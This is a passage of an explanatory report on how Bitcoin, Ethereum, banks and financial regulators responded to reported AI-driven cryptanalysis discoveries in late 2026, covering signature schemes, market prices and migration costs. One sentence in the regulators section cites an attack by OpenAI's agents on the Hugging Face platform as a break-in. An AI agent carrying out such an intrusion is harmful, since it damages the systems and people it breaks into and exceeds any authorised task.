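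The other method uses P-521, a much larger elliptic curve than Bitcoin's current one. A large quantum computer would break it. The developers included it because it keeps signatures short, works much like the software wallet makers already know, and leaves a wider safety margin if mathematical attacks improve. They rejected the smaller P-384 because Bitcoin has never removed a cryptographic assumption and they wanted to avoid another migration soon.

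| Signature | Size in bytes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, as Bitcoin uses it now | 64 | A 256-bit elliptic curve |
| P-521 | About 130 | A 521-bit elliptic curve |
| SHRINCS, at its smallest | 548 | Hashes |
| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 | Structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Nearly 8,000 | Hashes |

The figure for SHRINCS comes from Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Researchers Draft SHRINCS Post-Quantum Scheme* (2026), which reported a draft of the scheme on 19 November. Size matters because Bitcoin limits how much data fits in a block, and users pay fees based on the space their transactions take up. A typical simple payment counts as about 140 bytes, with each byte of signature data counted as a quarter of a byte. If SHRINCS got the same discount, it would add about 121 bytes to each payment. A block that holds 7,000 such payments would then hold about 3,800, and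 the fee for each would nearly double at the same price per byte.

SHRINCS keeps its signatures this small by having the wallet record which one-time keys it has used. It needs this record because it builds on one-time signatures like the "yes" or "no" scheme, where the signer reveals one of two secret numbers. If the signer later reveals the other number from the same pair, anyone can sign either answer. A wallet restored from an old backup may have an outdated record, so SHRINCS also has a fallback that doesn't need the record but produces longer signatures.

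The developers said they were very confident in the mathematics of SHRINCS but less confident that wallet makers would implement it correctly on a short timetable. They therefore suggested an option that requires both a SHRINCS signature and a P-521 signature.

Every wallet that uses P-521 alone would also have to prepare a SHRINCS method for the same coins. Bitcoin's users could then switch off P-521 later without locking anyone out. The design includes a "tripwire", a rule that would switch off P-521 automatically if someone publicly demonstrated a break. The developers acknowledge that the tripwire is not a security mechanism, since a thief would not reveal a break publicly. They intend it to persuade wallet makers that the switch-off could really happen.

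All of this was still an outline in early December. The developers had to finish the drafts and the code, other people had to review them, and users had to adopt them. CryptoDesk's *Bitcoin Developers Set a January Deadline After the $4 Billion Capitulation* (2026) rightly called January "a milestone, not a fix". On 8 December PYMNTS's *Bitcoin Defenders Back Protections Against Post-Quantum AI* (2026) reported that a group of cryptocurrency and finance companies had endorsed the effort. According to CoinLab's *BlackRock, Coinbase, Fidelity back Bitcoin post-quantum plan* (2026), the group's nine members, including BlackRock, Coinbase and Fidelity, will pay for, review and test the proposals. The money should help with testing, but the companies can't adopt the change for everyone.

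Even after that, each owner would have to move coins to a new address. Smith (2026), in *Bitcoin’s Quantum Upgrade Faces a Bigger Migration Problem*, thought this might be harder than the signatures themselves. Moving 100 million separate amounts, each in its own payment, would take about 100 days if every block held 7,000 of these payments and nothing else. Owners could shorten the dangerous period by first moving coins whose keys are visible.

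### Ethereum's larger job

Ethereum's developers began planning earlier but have more to replace. The plan in *Post-quantum security & Ethereum's 2026 roadmap* (Stańczak, 2025) covers both the layer that carries out payments and the layer on which computers agree about their order. The outline of Drake's March podcast, *Ethereum’s Quantum Strategy with Justin Drake*, lists "three layers, three upgrades". According to Bankless, Ethereum was then aiming to be ready by 2029, and Drake thought the industry should plan around 2032.

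Ethereum users sign payments on the same elliptic curve as Bitcoin users. They usually keep one address for years, so their first payment reveals the public key for all the funds that stay there. Bunker mode would therefore change their habits more than those of careful Bitcoin users.

The agreement layer depends on validators, computers that vote on each new block and whose owners have put down a deposit. Their signatures use a different curve, BLS12-381, which lets the network combine the signatures on thousands of votes into one short signature. Hash-based signatures can't be combined this way. Ethereum's researchers plan to replace the combined signature with a short mathematical proof that all the votes are valid, which takes more computing and much more new software than a longer signature.

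Protecting this layer became urgent in December. Roberts reported that Buterin had called the validators "no longer comfortably safe" and that he and others were rushing to build an upgrade. An attacker who could forge validators' votes could disrupt agreement about which payments count, even without the key to anyone's account. Stone reported that the Ethereum Foundation had called another curve, BN254, insecure. Programs on Ethereum use BN254 to check proofs, including those for services that bundle many people's payments. A forged proof could let a thief take money from such a service.

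The Wall Street Journal's *Bitcoin’s Backers Race to Shore Up Defenses Amid Fears of AI-Powered Attack* (2026) said people consider Bitcoin less secure than other cryptocurrencies against AI and quantum computers because it runs on older technology. In early December, though, the most specific public warnings about particular curves concerned Ethereum. Ethereum has the advantage of users who are accustomed to regular upgrades. Neither currency had moved its main network to post-quantum signatures.

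### Coins that nobody moves

No upgrade can protect coins whose owners do nothing. Some of the 6 million early coins belong to people who have died or lost their keys, and others to people who are simply waiting, but the public record does not show which.

Some leading figures in Bitcoin want to set a deadline after which the network would refuse to move coins from old addresses. They fear that thieves could otherwise steal and sell millions of coins, which would hurt every other holder. Opponents reply that freezing someone's money is what banks and governments do, and that Bitcoin exists to prevent it. Prior (2026) reported in *Nine Bitcoin Developers Target January 2027 Deadline For Quantum-Resistant Signatures* that Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy is one of the largest owners of bitcoin, rejected a freeze. The developers of the December design took no position as a group, and their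 new address works with or without a freeze.

A freeze would certainly take money from some rightful owners, such as a prisoner who missed the deadline or an heir who found the keys too late. Without a freeze, the same people would lose their coins only if somebody broke the curve, but the coins would then go to a thief. A long notice period would make a freeze much fairer, but the longer Bitcoin's users argue, the less notice they could give.

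Drake's podcast also covered a way to recover some frozen coins. Most modern wallets use hashes to generate their secret keys from a list of 12 or 24 words, so a thief who calculated a secret key from the public one would still not know the words. The network could therefore release frozen coins to anyone who proved they knew the words, without requiring them to reveal the list. Nakamoto's coins are older than these word lists, so this method could not recover them.

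## What market prices showed

Cryptocurrency prices barely moved after OpenAI's October release or after Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November. But within three days of the NSA's warning on 2 December, Bitcoin had lost nearly a third of its value. Most traders knew only what the news reported about the secret discoveries, so prices reflect what investors believed about encryption and are weak evidence of whether anyone can break it.

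### The calm in October

On 12 October Roberts wrote that the release had caused "barely a ripple in the market". He found this encouraging because it suggested that leaders in cryptocurrency and finance had at least some time to decide what to do.

A small price move is about what you would expect even if investors had taken the warnings seriously. Suppose a bitcoin is worth $60,000 if its signatures hold and $6,000 if someone breaks them. An investor who sees no chance of a break will pay $60,000. One who sees a 1% chance will pay 99% of $60,000 plus 1% of $6,000, which is $59,460, or 0.9% less. Bitcoin often moves by 2% or 3% in a day for no obvious reason, so nobody could pick out that drop on a chart.

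If every investor had raised their estimate of the risk from zero to the 5% chance of trouble that Haseeb Qureshi allowed for, Bitcoin's price would have fallen by 4.5%, a large but not unusual one-day drop.

The calm in the market rules out a widespread belief that a break was near. If investors had come to think a break was as likely as not, the price would have dropped by about 45%. There could still have been a small risk, or a large one that investors misjudged. Some investors may also have already allowed for a break after years of reading about quantum computers, and their trading would have moved the price only if the warnings changed their minds.

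Investors may well have misjudged the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have said only that they found the weaknesses "in recent months", so one or both companies may already have known of a weakness while the market was calm. Roberts's inference was therefore too generous. The calm showed how much time investors thought they had, and many of them changed their minds within a single morning seven weeks later.

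### The slide before the warning

Bitcoin fell a long way during the autumn. Faisal (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes Below $50,000 for the First Time Since August 2024*, reported on 5 December that it was heading for a ninth straight weekly loss. By that count, the first loss came in the week of OpenAI's release, which suggests a link, but Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, traced the downward trend to a $6.3 billion breach at the exchange Binance, also in October.

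Bitcoin's losses were worse in November. According to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026), the low on 5 December was about half the 4 November price, which implies a price of roughly $82,000 on 4 November. Bitcoin had dropped to about $59,000 by 30 November, so more than half of the fall between those dates came before the NSA made any statement. Inquisitr cites a CNBC headline that attributed the entire fall to AI encryption fears.

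Those fears may have contributed to the slow decline, since AI results and rumours about encryption kept appearing all month. Nobody has separated their effect from that of the Binance breach or ordinary selling, and it is hard to see how anyone could, so the decline is poor evidence for any one of these causes.

30 November is a clearer test because the rumours about RSA peaked and Anthropic's papers came out that day. The price ticker on Basis Desk's *Anthropic AI Cryptanalysis Does Not Break Bitcoin or RSA* (2026) showed Bitcoin at $58,882, down 1.8%, and Ether, the currency of Ethereum, at $1,633, down 1.6%. Two other large coins, Solana and XRP, had fallen by almost the same amount, and falls of this size are ordinary for a single day.

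Bitcoin rose above $60,000 on Tuesday 1 December, judging by Inquisitr's comparison of its later price with that day's high. Holders seem to have accepted the cryptographers' correct view that the papers were about the replacement standards and did not affect Bitcoin's signatures. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that the exchange Coinbase made the same point in a blog post.

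### The fall in December

| Date | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 November | $58,882 | $1,633 |
| Wednesday 2 December, afternoon | Above $59,000 | – |
| Thursday 3 December, morning low | $50,926 | – |
| Friday 4 December, 18:35 GMT | $49,581 | $1,550 |
| Saturday 5 December | $40,907 at its lowest | About $1,280 |
| Monday 7 December | Above $48,000 | – |
| Tuesday 8 December | $46,615 | – |

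The NSA issued its warning on Wednesday, but Bitcoin was still near $59,500 on Thursday morning, according to VPNLab.io's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 on AI cryptography fears* (2026). Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reported that it was down 13% by 7:13 a.m. in New York. That is about five times an ordinary daily move, and Faisal called the day's fall the steepest since February. Traders usually react to clear news within minutes, so the delay suggests that they did not at first know what to make of the warning, about which the agencies had disclosed little.

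Shares did not fall with Bitcoin that Thursday. The ticker beside *Bitcoin Just Crashed Below $54,000 as the NSA Raises Alarms* (Duprey, 2026) showed the S&P 500 up 0.11%, the Dow Jones down 0.12% and the Nasdaq 100, which contains many technology companies, up 1.28%. Bitcoin's fall therefore did not come from a general loss of confidence in the economy.

The best evidence that investors were worried about encryption is what they bought. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026), a Reuters report, described a surge in cybersecurity shares and in coins that advertise protection against quantum computers. In 24 hours NEAR rose by nearly 10%, Zcash by around 30% and the much smaller Quantus by nearly 40%. If investors had simply wanted to get out of cryptocurrency, these coins should have fallen too.

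Buyers may not have looked closely at what they were buying, though, since Zcash's post-quantum products were still in development. The gains were also comparatively small. NEAR's market value rose by about $500 million, while Friday's fall in Bitcoin took another $100 billion off the whole cryptocurrency market.

### Forced sales and a false rumour

Forced selling, as well as fear of a break, pushed prices down. Many traders buy Bitcoin with borrowed money. Someone who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of bitcoin loses the entire stake if the price falls by 10%, so the exchange sells the coins at about that point to recover the loan. This sale, called a liquidation, happens whatever the trader thinks about the encryption risk. Each one lowers the price a little more and can trigger another. Inquisitr put liquidations across all cryptocurrencies at more than $2.2 billion in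 the 24 hours to Thursday morning.

By Friday investors had other worries too. In The Korea Times' *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026), the market analyst Fawad Razaqzada pointed to expectations about US interest rates. International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off* (2026) reported that losses in traditional markets had added to the pressure. The investor Anthony Pompliano later cited withdrawals of more than $1.8 billion from exchange-traded funds, which let investors own bitcoin without handling keys, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Trades at $46,615 as Pompliano Rejects AI Encryption Rumors* (2026). The withdrawals are weak evidence of a separate cause, because investors may have taken their money out for fear that encryption would be broken.

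On Friday afternoon the former hedge-fund manager Martin Shkreli, citing unnamed sources, posted a rumour that OpenAI had told US intelligence agencies of a proof that P = BQP. BQP is the class of problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently, so the proof would mean that ordinary computers can, in theory, efficiently solve them too, including factoring and discrete logarithms. Quantum computers would lose much of their purpose.

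Shares in the quantum computer makers IonQ, Rigetti Computing and D-Wave Quantum each fell more than 10% after the post. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied the post's claim that evening. Inquisitr reported that Shkreli told a critic he had only passed on what he heard in a phone call.

Bitcoin kept falling after OpenAI denied the rumour. It lost 17% between Friday evening in London and its low early on Saturday, more than it had lost on Thursday. The rumour was the main encryption news in that period, but it may not explain the whole fall, because forced sales continued over the weekend. Quantum-computing share prices clearly followed a mistaken belief.

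On Saturday Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement. It confirmed that the weaknesses were real and did not mention Bitcoin, yet by Monday Bitcoin's price was up 17% from its low. The rise makes sense if some investors had feared something much worse than the companies described.

### Reading a probability from the fall

The October arithmetic can also be done in reverse, using a fall in Bitcoin's price to estimate how likely investors thought a break was. The estimate assumes that fear of a break was the only cause of the fall and that investors had no such fear beforehand. It also depends on how much of Bitcoin's value they expected a break to destroy.

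| Fall in Bitcoin's price | Chance of a break, if it would destroy 90% of the value | If it would destroy 50% | If it would destroy 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8%, on 30 November | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 14%, on 3 December | 16% | 28% | 47% |
| 31%, from 2 to 5 December | 34% | 62% | Over 100%, which is impossible |

The price alone is consistent with either a moderate chance of ruin or a large chance of a setback that Bitcoin would survive. Even the 90% column is hard to take literally, because it would mean that within three days investors went from seeing no danger to seeing a one-in-three chance of a break, then cut that to about one in five by Monday. Almost nothing became public in those days about whether anyone could break Bitcoin's own curve. Forced sales and the rumour explain the weekend low more easily than such a large and brief change of mind.

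Ether fell 5% between Monday and Friday evening, while Bitcoin fell 16%. By Saturday the gap had narrowed, with Ether down about 22% for the week and Bitcoin about 30%. Justin Drake had said on Thursday that two of Ethereum's other curves were more exposed than Bitcoin's, so if investors had been thinking only about which signatures were weakest, Ether should have fallen more than Bitcoin.

They may have been thinking about repairs instead. Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered wrote on Friday that Bitcoin's decentralised governance makes it harder to coordinate an upgrade than on most other blockchains, according to Inquisitr. Bitcoin's last upgrade took three years. Kendrick halved his 2027 forecast for Bitcoin from $200,000 to $100,000. The new forecast was still about twice the price on the day he wrote, which suggests he did not expect anyone to break Bitcoin, though newspapers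 treated the cut as bad news.

Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at Bernstein, called Bitcoin's price "a prediction market" on whether the upgrade would arrive before quantum computers did. In a prediction market, a contract might pay $1 if a stated event happens by a stated date, so a price of 20 cents suggests a chance of about 20%. Bitcoin's price isn't tied to a single event in this way, and it also responds to interest rates, thefts from exchanges and investor sentiment unrelated to encryption. Chhugani's comparison also left out the possibility that had caused the alarm, a mathematical attack that needs no quantum computer.

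### Whether investors overreacted

Several people in the industry thought the market had overreacted. Ouriel Ohayon of the trading company eToro told the BBC that it was "over-reacting to an alert that is not immediate". James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares noted that nobody had demonstrated an attack on Bitcoin. Cameron Winklevoss, co-founder of the exchange Gemini, pointed out that Bitcoin does not use P-256, the elliptic curve that worried people most. All three work for businesses that do better when people hold cryptocurrency.

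Winklevoss was right about the curve, but a weakness in one curve can be a reason to worry about related ones. Ohayon's argument is weaker, because a future danger can lower the price today. What someone will pay for a bitcoin depends on what they expect to sell it for later, so an investor who plans to hold for ten years should care about a break in year five, even if every wallet is safe this week.

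PYMNTS's *Crypto's AI Security Threat Could Hit Prices Before It Hits Wallets* (2026) warned that the threat could lower crypto prices before it led to thefts. Developers need months or years to replace a signature scheme, but investors can sell in seconds. Investors had already started selling by the time the analysis appeared on 4 December, and holders had lost money without a thief having to forge a signature.

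## How financial regulators and banks prepared

By early December, financial regulators in several countries had told banks to replace their encryption faster, but the main deadlines had not changed. Much of what the regulators asked for was already in the industry's plans to protect against quantum computers. The AI discoveries made those plans more urgent and raised the possibility that encryption could be broken without warning.

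### Plans made for quantum computers

Banks and their regulators were working on migration at least a year before OpenAI's October release. In October 2025 GFMA (2025), a global trade body for banks and securities firms, set out principles and practical steps, drawing on earlier guidance from Britain, Europol and the World Economic Forum. The following January, the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies, published *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The group gave quantum computers as its reason for acting. It suggested finishing by 2035, but wrote that the roadmap did not set "guidance or regulatory expectations".

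In the same month, Europol's *Prioritising Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration Activities in Financial Services* (2026) addressed which systems a bank should convert first.

### From July to October the main worry was hacking

In the summer, regulators discussing AI focused mostly on its ability to find flaws in software. The Bank of England's July financial stability report warned of models "increasingly capable of identifying and exploiting software vulnerabilities" (reported in MLex, *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns*, 2026). UK Finance (2026), the trade body for British banks, took the main message to be that AI could make attacks faster, larger and cheaper, and leave banks less time to fix each flaw.

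Defending against this kind of attack is different from replacing encryption. A software flaw is a mistake in one program, and the maker can often correct it within days. A weakness in an elliptic curve affects every program that uses the curve, even those with no mistakes, and the only fix is to switch to something else.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, made the firmest demand of the summer. Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks* on 7 July that banks had until 31 October to fix gaps in their defences against AI-driven attacks. The order covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and Pape thought US regulators might eventually ask for something similar. The deadline fell 25 days after OpenAI's release, but the ECB had set it three months before the release.

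A week after the release, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that US and European regulators were examining banks more closely. Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI models, whether AI agents helped defend their networks, and whether they could control systems that act with little supervision. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from attacks. An executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months.

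The incidents that Anand and colleagues mention are break-ins, including a hack of South Korean banks and the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, so this does not appear to be a reaction to the October mathematics, despite the date.

The ECB's annual review of banks, published in November, suggests that many still had a lot of ordinary security work to do. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported deficiencies at 92% of lenders and poor supervisory scores at nearly three-quarters. The people who would have to replace the encryption therefore already had many other problems to fix, though these figures are a poor guide to how ready banks were for a failure of encryption.

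### Regulators turn to encryption

The Bank of England was urging firms to move quickly on encryption before either of the announcements that alarmed the public. Clancy (2026), in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*, reported its message to an industry roundtable early on 30 November, hours before Anthropic published its lattice papers. The Bank had also named replacing encryption as a priority in its November report on financial stability.

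On 1 December Katharine Braddick, head of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, gave evidence to Parliament's Treasury Committee. According to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026), she said regulators were concerned about recent research on cryptography, and the PRA urged firms to make contingency plans for cryptographic weaknesses. Anthropic's papers had come out the day before. They were about the replacement standards, so on their own they would have been an odd reason to adopt those standards sooner.

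Braddick told the committee that regulators had expected quantum computing to be the danger to encryption, but that it now looked as though the danger might come from advanced AI. The PRA was already talking to banks about the possibility. The *Financial Times* quoted her in a report that also appeared in Arabic, as *البنوك تستعد لدفع فاتورة سيبرانية بمليارات الدولارات* (Arnold, Foy and colleagues, 2026).

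A contingency plan covers the case where a cryptographic method fails before the bank has replaced it. A bank might decide in advance which services to suspend, which payments to confirm by phone, and how to prove to another bank that an instruction is genuine when neither trusts the signature. The request for these plans was the regulators' most direct response to AI, because a mathematical break could come with less warning than a quantum computer.

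The next day the Bank of England held the first meeting of its Systemic Resilience Council, which brings regulators together with senior people from banks and from the companies that run payment systems and other shared infrastructure. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the Bank had told lenders there to move to post-quantum cryptography as quickly as possible. The NSA issued its public warning the same day, but that can't have been the reason for the meeting, because the Bank had planned the council in November and Braddick had announced the meeting's date on the Tuesday. Officials may still have known of the discoveries privately.

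The account of what the Bank of England told lenders comes from two unnamed people, and some retellings made it stronger. The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) said the Bank was pressing lenders to adopt the new cryptography "immediately", which no large bank could do. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, had already made a more precise demand, that the most important institutions should try to move faster than the national timetable. It has not published a date for them.

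The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators around the world. On 3 December its deputy secretary general, Martin Moloney, told a conference in London that it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to" in dealing with cyber risks, The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn* reported. He gave two reasons. Governments treat these risks as a matter of national security and may disagree about what to do. And the regulators' usual remedy, making banks hold more capital, is not necessarily the right one.

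Capital is money from shareholders that absorbs losses. If borrowers fail to repay £1 billion, a bank with £5 billion of capital can absorb the loss and keep operating. The same capital could cover £1 billion stolen with forged signatures, but the bank still wouldn't know which future instructions were genuine. Moloney expected national cybersecurity centres to play an important part, which makes sense because they may know what the weakness is and most bank supervisors probably don't.

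The Swiss regulator, FINMA, told institutions the same day to "plan the migration to quantum-safe encryption in advance". It cited a survey that found that action plans and concrete strategies were missing.

By 6 December the ECB was preparing a letter to the heads of the largest euro-area banks, urging them to speed up their preparations and asking how far they had got, according to one person who spoke to Arnold and colleagues. The ECB has to make the same preparations because it helps run TARGET, the system euro-area banks use to pay one another. Sexton (2026), in *Regulators tell lenders to speed up quantum protection for borrower data*, wondered whether the US Federal Reserve would repeat the foreign warnings at its meeting the following week. That meeting is mainly for setting interest rates, so silence on the warnings would not mean much.

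The October release probably contributed to all this, but its effect is hard to separate from that of later developments. The Bank of England's emphasis changed between its July and November reports. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in that period, but other AI proofs also came out then, and estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break encryption had been falling all year. Arnold and colleagues write that regulators pointed to the laboratories' recent progress in mathematics as a reason to hurry. That is the clearest link to October, although by December the progress also included Anthropic's lattice papers and the secret discoveries.

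### Why nobody moved the deadline

Central banks and regulators feared that earlier target dates would cause panic, according to people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The fear is understandable, because if the Bank of England had moved its target date from 2031 to 2028 in the week of the NSA's warning, many people would have concluded that it expected public-key encryption to be broken by 2028, and some might have moved their money.

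Leaving the dates alone also makes it harder for managers to get money for new encryption, because a legal deadline is a strong argument when other projects are competing for the same funds. In its November report, the Bank of England listed encryption among several large investments that firms face, along with AI and tokenisation (recording assets such as bonds as digital tokens). Supervisors can partly make up for this by pressing banks privately. A letter from the ECB asking for a progress report gives a chief executive a reason to make progress and doesn't alarm depositors.

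### How a bank replaces its encryption

A single payment made through a phone app can rely on public-key cryptography in at least five places, three of which involve another organisation's system. The phone checks the certificate of the bank's server and agrees a key with it. The server checks the payment for fraud using another company's system, over a second encrypted connection. The bank signs the instruction and sends it to a payment network. Overnight, it copies the record to a cloud company's data centre over another encrypted connection. The app also carries a signature, which the phone checked when it installed the latest update.

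The bank first has to list all such places. Software can search the bank's own programs and watch its network for the names of old algorithms, but it can't inspect a supplier's sealed equipment, and it won't find a program that runs once a year. To decide what to do first, the bank also needs to know who is responsible for each system and how long its data must stay secret.

Next, the bank ranks the systems. PQShield's *Europol*, a summary by a company that sells post-quantum technology, describes the method in Europol's report as weighing the quantum risk to each system against the time needed to migrate it. The bank should start on a system that must keep data secret for decades and takes six years to replace before one that protects card numbers and takes six months. Some systems that seem urgent can wait. When you pay by card in a shop and the terminal contacts your bank, the chip is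 usually authenticated with a secret key that it shares with the bank. A flaw in elliptic curves would not reveal that key.

Then the bank has to press its suppliers, because it can't rewrite software it doesn't own. It can ask each supplier for a date, require post-quantum support in new contracts, and look for another supplier if the answer is unsatisfactory. A small bank has little influence over a giant cloud company, but it benefits along with the company's other customers when the company upgrades. If a supplier to fifty banks is late, all fifty wait, and Business Quarter noted that this makes shared suppliers a risk to more than one lender at a time.

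Post-quantum signatures are longer than current ones, so engineers test them before changing live systems. A 500-byte payment message would be 564 bytes once signed with ECDSA, but 2,920 with the smallest version of ML-DSA. An old program that leaves 256 bytes for a signature may reject the new one or cut off the end, and either way the payment fails. Engineers first try the change on a copy of the system, then on a small share of real traffic, with a quick way to switch back.

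The replacement involves adding the new method and removing the old one. For signatures, a bank is protected only once it removes the old method, because an attacker who can forge old signatures can use them for as long as the bank accepts them. A bank could therefore report that all its systems support post-quantum signatures and still be as exposed as before.

A bank can't switch off the old signatures alone, because other institutions may still be sending them, so it gains little by finishing years before they do. Suppose a payment network connects 200 banks, and each has a 99% chance of being ready on the agreed day. If their delays are independent, the chance that all 200 are ready is 13%. Otherwise, the network has to postpone the change, keep accepting weak signatures from the banks that aren't ready, or cut those banks off. FS-ISAC, a group through which financial firms share security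 information, called for a coordinated global timetable for this reason, according to American Banker's *FS-ISAC*.

Banks should also make their algorithms easier to replace next time by building in cryptographic agility. In this design, programs send data to a central service for signing, and the service selects the algorithm. To replace an algorithm, a bank changes the service and tests what depends on it, which is far less work than searching thousands of programs. Systems built this way take longer to build at first, so a bank in a hurry may be tempted to leave agility out. That would be risky because CIRG expects better attacks on the replacement standards too.

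### Where it stalls

Most banks seem to have stalled early in their preparations. The European Banking Authority surveyed 85 banks in 2026 and found that 8% had a working roadmap for migration, according to Arnold and colleagues. Hong Kong's monetary authority gave its banks an initial score of 2.3 out of 10 for quantum readiness and said that half had no formal plan. On 4 December, Pratt (2026) also wrote in *For banks, post-quantum security presents huge risks* that the industry had made little progress despite years of warnings.

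These surveys measure planning more than protection. A bank may have an excellent roadmap without having converted anything, or have no roadmap but already use post-quantum key agreement on its website because its cloud company switched it on. Planning is still reasonable to measure, because a bank needs a plan for the parts that nobody else will upgrade for it.

Banks started slowly partly because the first step is expensive and achieves nothing a customer or shareholder would notice, and partly because some of their equipment is hard to update. A bank can update a web server overnight, but cash machines and the sealed devices that store its most important keys may need an engineer's visit or a new part that the maker may not sell yet.

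In the December warnings, regulators told banks to hurry but could not tell them which algorithm was weak, and therefore which systems to convert first. Several senior executives at British and European banks said their banks would have to speed up, but some thought it would take months just to work out what the threat meant for them.

HSBC, Britain's largest bank, told all its technology staff to spend the rest of the year strengthening its cyber defences, according to CFi.CN's *AI威胁银行加密安全 英央行敦促加速后量子升级* (2026). The order looks more like a response to hacking than to the encryption warnings, because four weeks is far too little time to replace the bank's cryptography. In that time, staff could fix many software flaws and perhaps improve a list of where the bank uses cryptography.

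### How long a bank has

A bank can check whether it has started its migration too late with a simple rule, often named after the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca. The bank adds the number of years its data must stay secret to the number of years the migration will take. If the total is greater than the number of years until someone can break the encryption, some of the data will be exposed.

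If a bank's records must stay secret for ten years and its migration will take five, the records it sends under the old encryption on the last day before the migration ends must stay secret until year 15. A break at any time within those fifteen years would therefore expose some records, provided that an eavesdropper had recorded them, and the amount exposed would depend on when the break came.

| Years until the break | Records exposed while they still need to be secret |
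|---|---|
| 15 or more | None |
| 12 | Three years' worth, sent in years 2 to 5 |
| 8 | Seven years' worth, from two years ago to year 5 |
| 3 | Twelve years' worth, from seven years ago to year 5 |

The table is based on the assumption that the bank converts everything on the last day. A bank that converts its most sensitive systems first would lose much less.

Some of the records in the last two rows are from before the migration began, so part of the damage is already done. But finishing in three years instead of five would remove two years' worth of records from every row except the first. A regulator can see that speed helps without knowing when the encryption will be broken, and needs the exact date only to decide how much to spend on a faster migration.

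By the same rule, a British bank that follows the official timetable and converts its priority systems by 1 January 2031 is relying on the old encryption to stay secure until the start of 2041 if those systems hold data that must stay secret for ten years. Pratt wrote that quantum computers could become a real threat by 2029. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, who knows more than most people about the AI discoveries, told the *Financial Times* that the British dates were sufficient but would stay under review. Both can be right if most of what a bank sends loses its value quickly, as card numbers and details of secret takeovers do. Some data, such as a customer's date of birth, keeps its value for longer.

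A forger can exploit a signature only while people still trust it, so for signatures the first number in the sum is usually zero, and the bank just needs to finish before the break. Long-term contracts are an exception. A forger who could imitate old signatures in 2040 might produce a false mortgage agreement dated 2026, and a court would have to decide whether to believe it. A bank can prevent this fairly cheaply by adding a dated post-quantum signature to all its archived contracts while the old signatures are still secure.

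### The bill

Boston Consulting Group estimated that the transition would cost the world's banks $25 billion if they have to hurry and about $12 billion if it is more orderly, Arnold and colleagues reported. According to CFi.CN, the firm's estimate for British banks was $625 million to $1.2 billion. Each end of that range is about 5% of the corresponding global figure, so the British range probably comes from the same two scenarios.

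If those figures are right, rushing the migration roughly doubles its cost, probably in part because banks would have to replace equipment early. If a cash machine costs $20,000 and lasts ten years, for example, replacing it after five wastes $10,000 of useful life. Waiting until it wears out and then buying one with the new cryptography adds almost no cost. Banks in a hurry would also be competing for the same few specialists. The figures are best treated as a guide to scale, because the consultants who estimated them sell advice on projects like this and nobody has much experience of migrating a whole bank.

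Finishing sooner would cost the extra $13 billion. Whether that is worth paying depends on how likely it is that the encryption will be broken in the years saved, which banks cannot judge while the discoveries stay secret. Regulators with access to classified briefings are better placed to decide. They asked banks to move quickly but set no deadlines, which suggests that they did not think the danger justified speed at any cost.

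Investors had expected AI to save banks money. One prominent investor in European banks told the *Financial Times* that there was clearly a scenario in which cybersecurity spending used up those savings.

PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reported that some bankers were increasingly frustrated at having to pay AI companies for protection against threats that AI had made worse. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorganChase, compared it to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists".

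The comparison works fairly well for hacking, because a model that is good at finding flaws in a bank's software helps both attackers and defenders, and the bank may feel it has to buy access to keep up. It works less well for encryption. The weaknesses were in the mathematics before any AI company looked for them, and another government could have found them and kept quiet. A bank also does not have to buy the remedy from Anthropic or OpenAI, because NIST publishes ML-KEM and ML-DSA for anyone to use for free. Most of the migration money will go to equipment makers, software suppliers, consultants and the bank's own engineers.

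## What technology companies and AI laboratories did

Technology companies can change their encryption faster than banks, and they make the browsers, phone software and cloud services that banks are waiting for. By December several were urging customers to change their encryption quickly, and one had brought its own deadline for the change forward by two years. Anthropic and OpenAI also had to decide whether their models should look for weaknesses, and whom to tell about any they found.

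### The statement by eight companies

A few hours after the NSA's warning on 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle responded with a two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). The companies "strongly support" the US government's advice to move to NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible, and say they are working to help organisations and governments do so.

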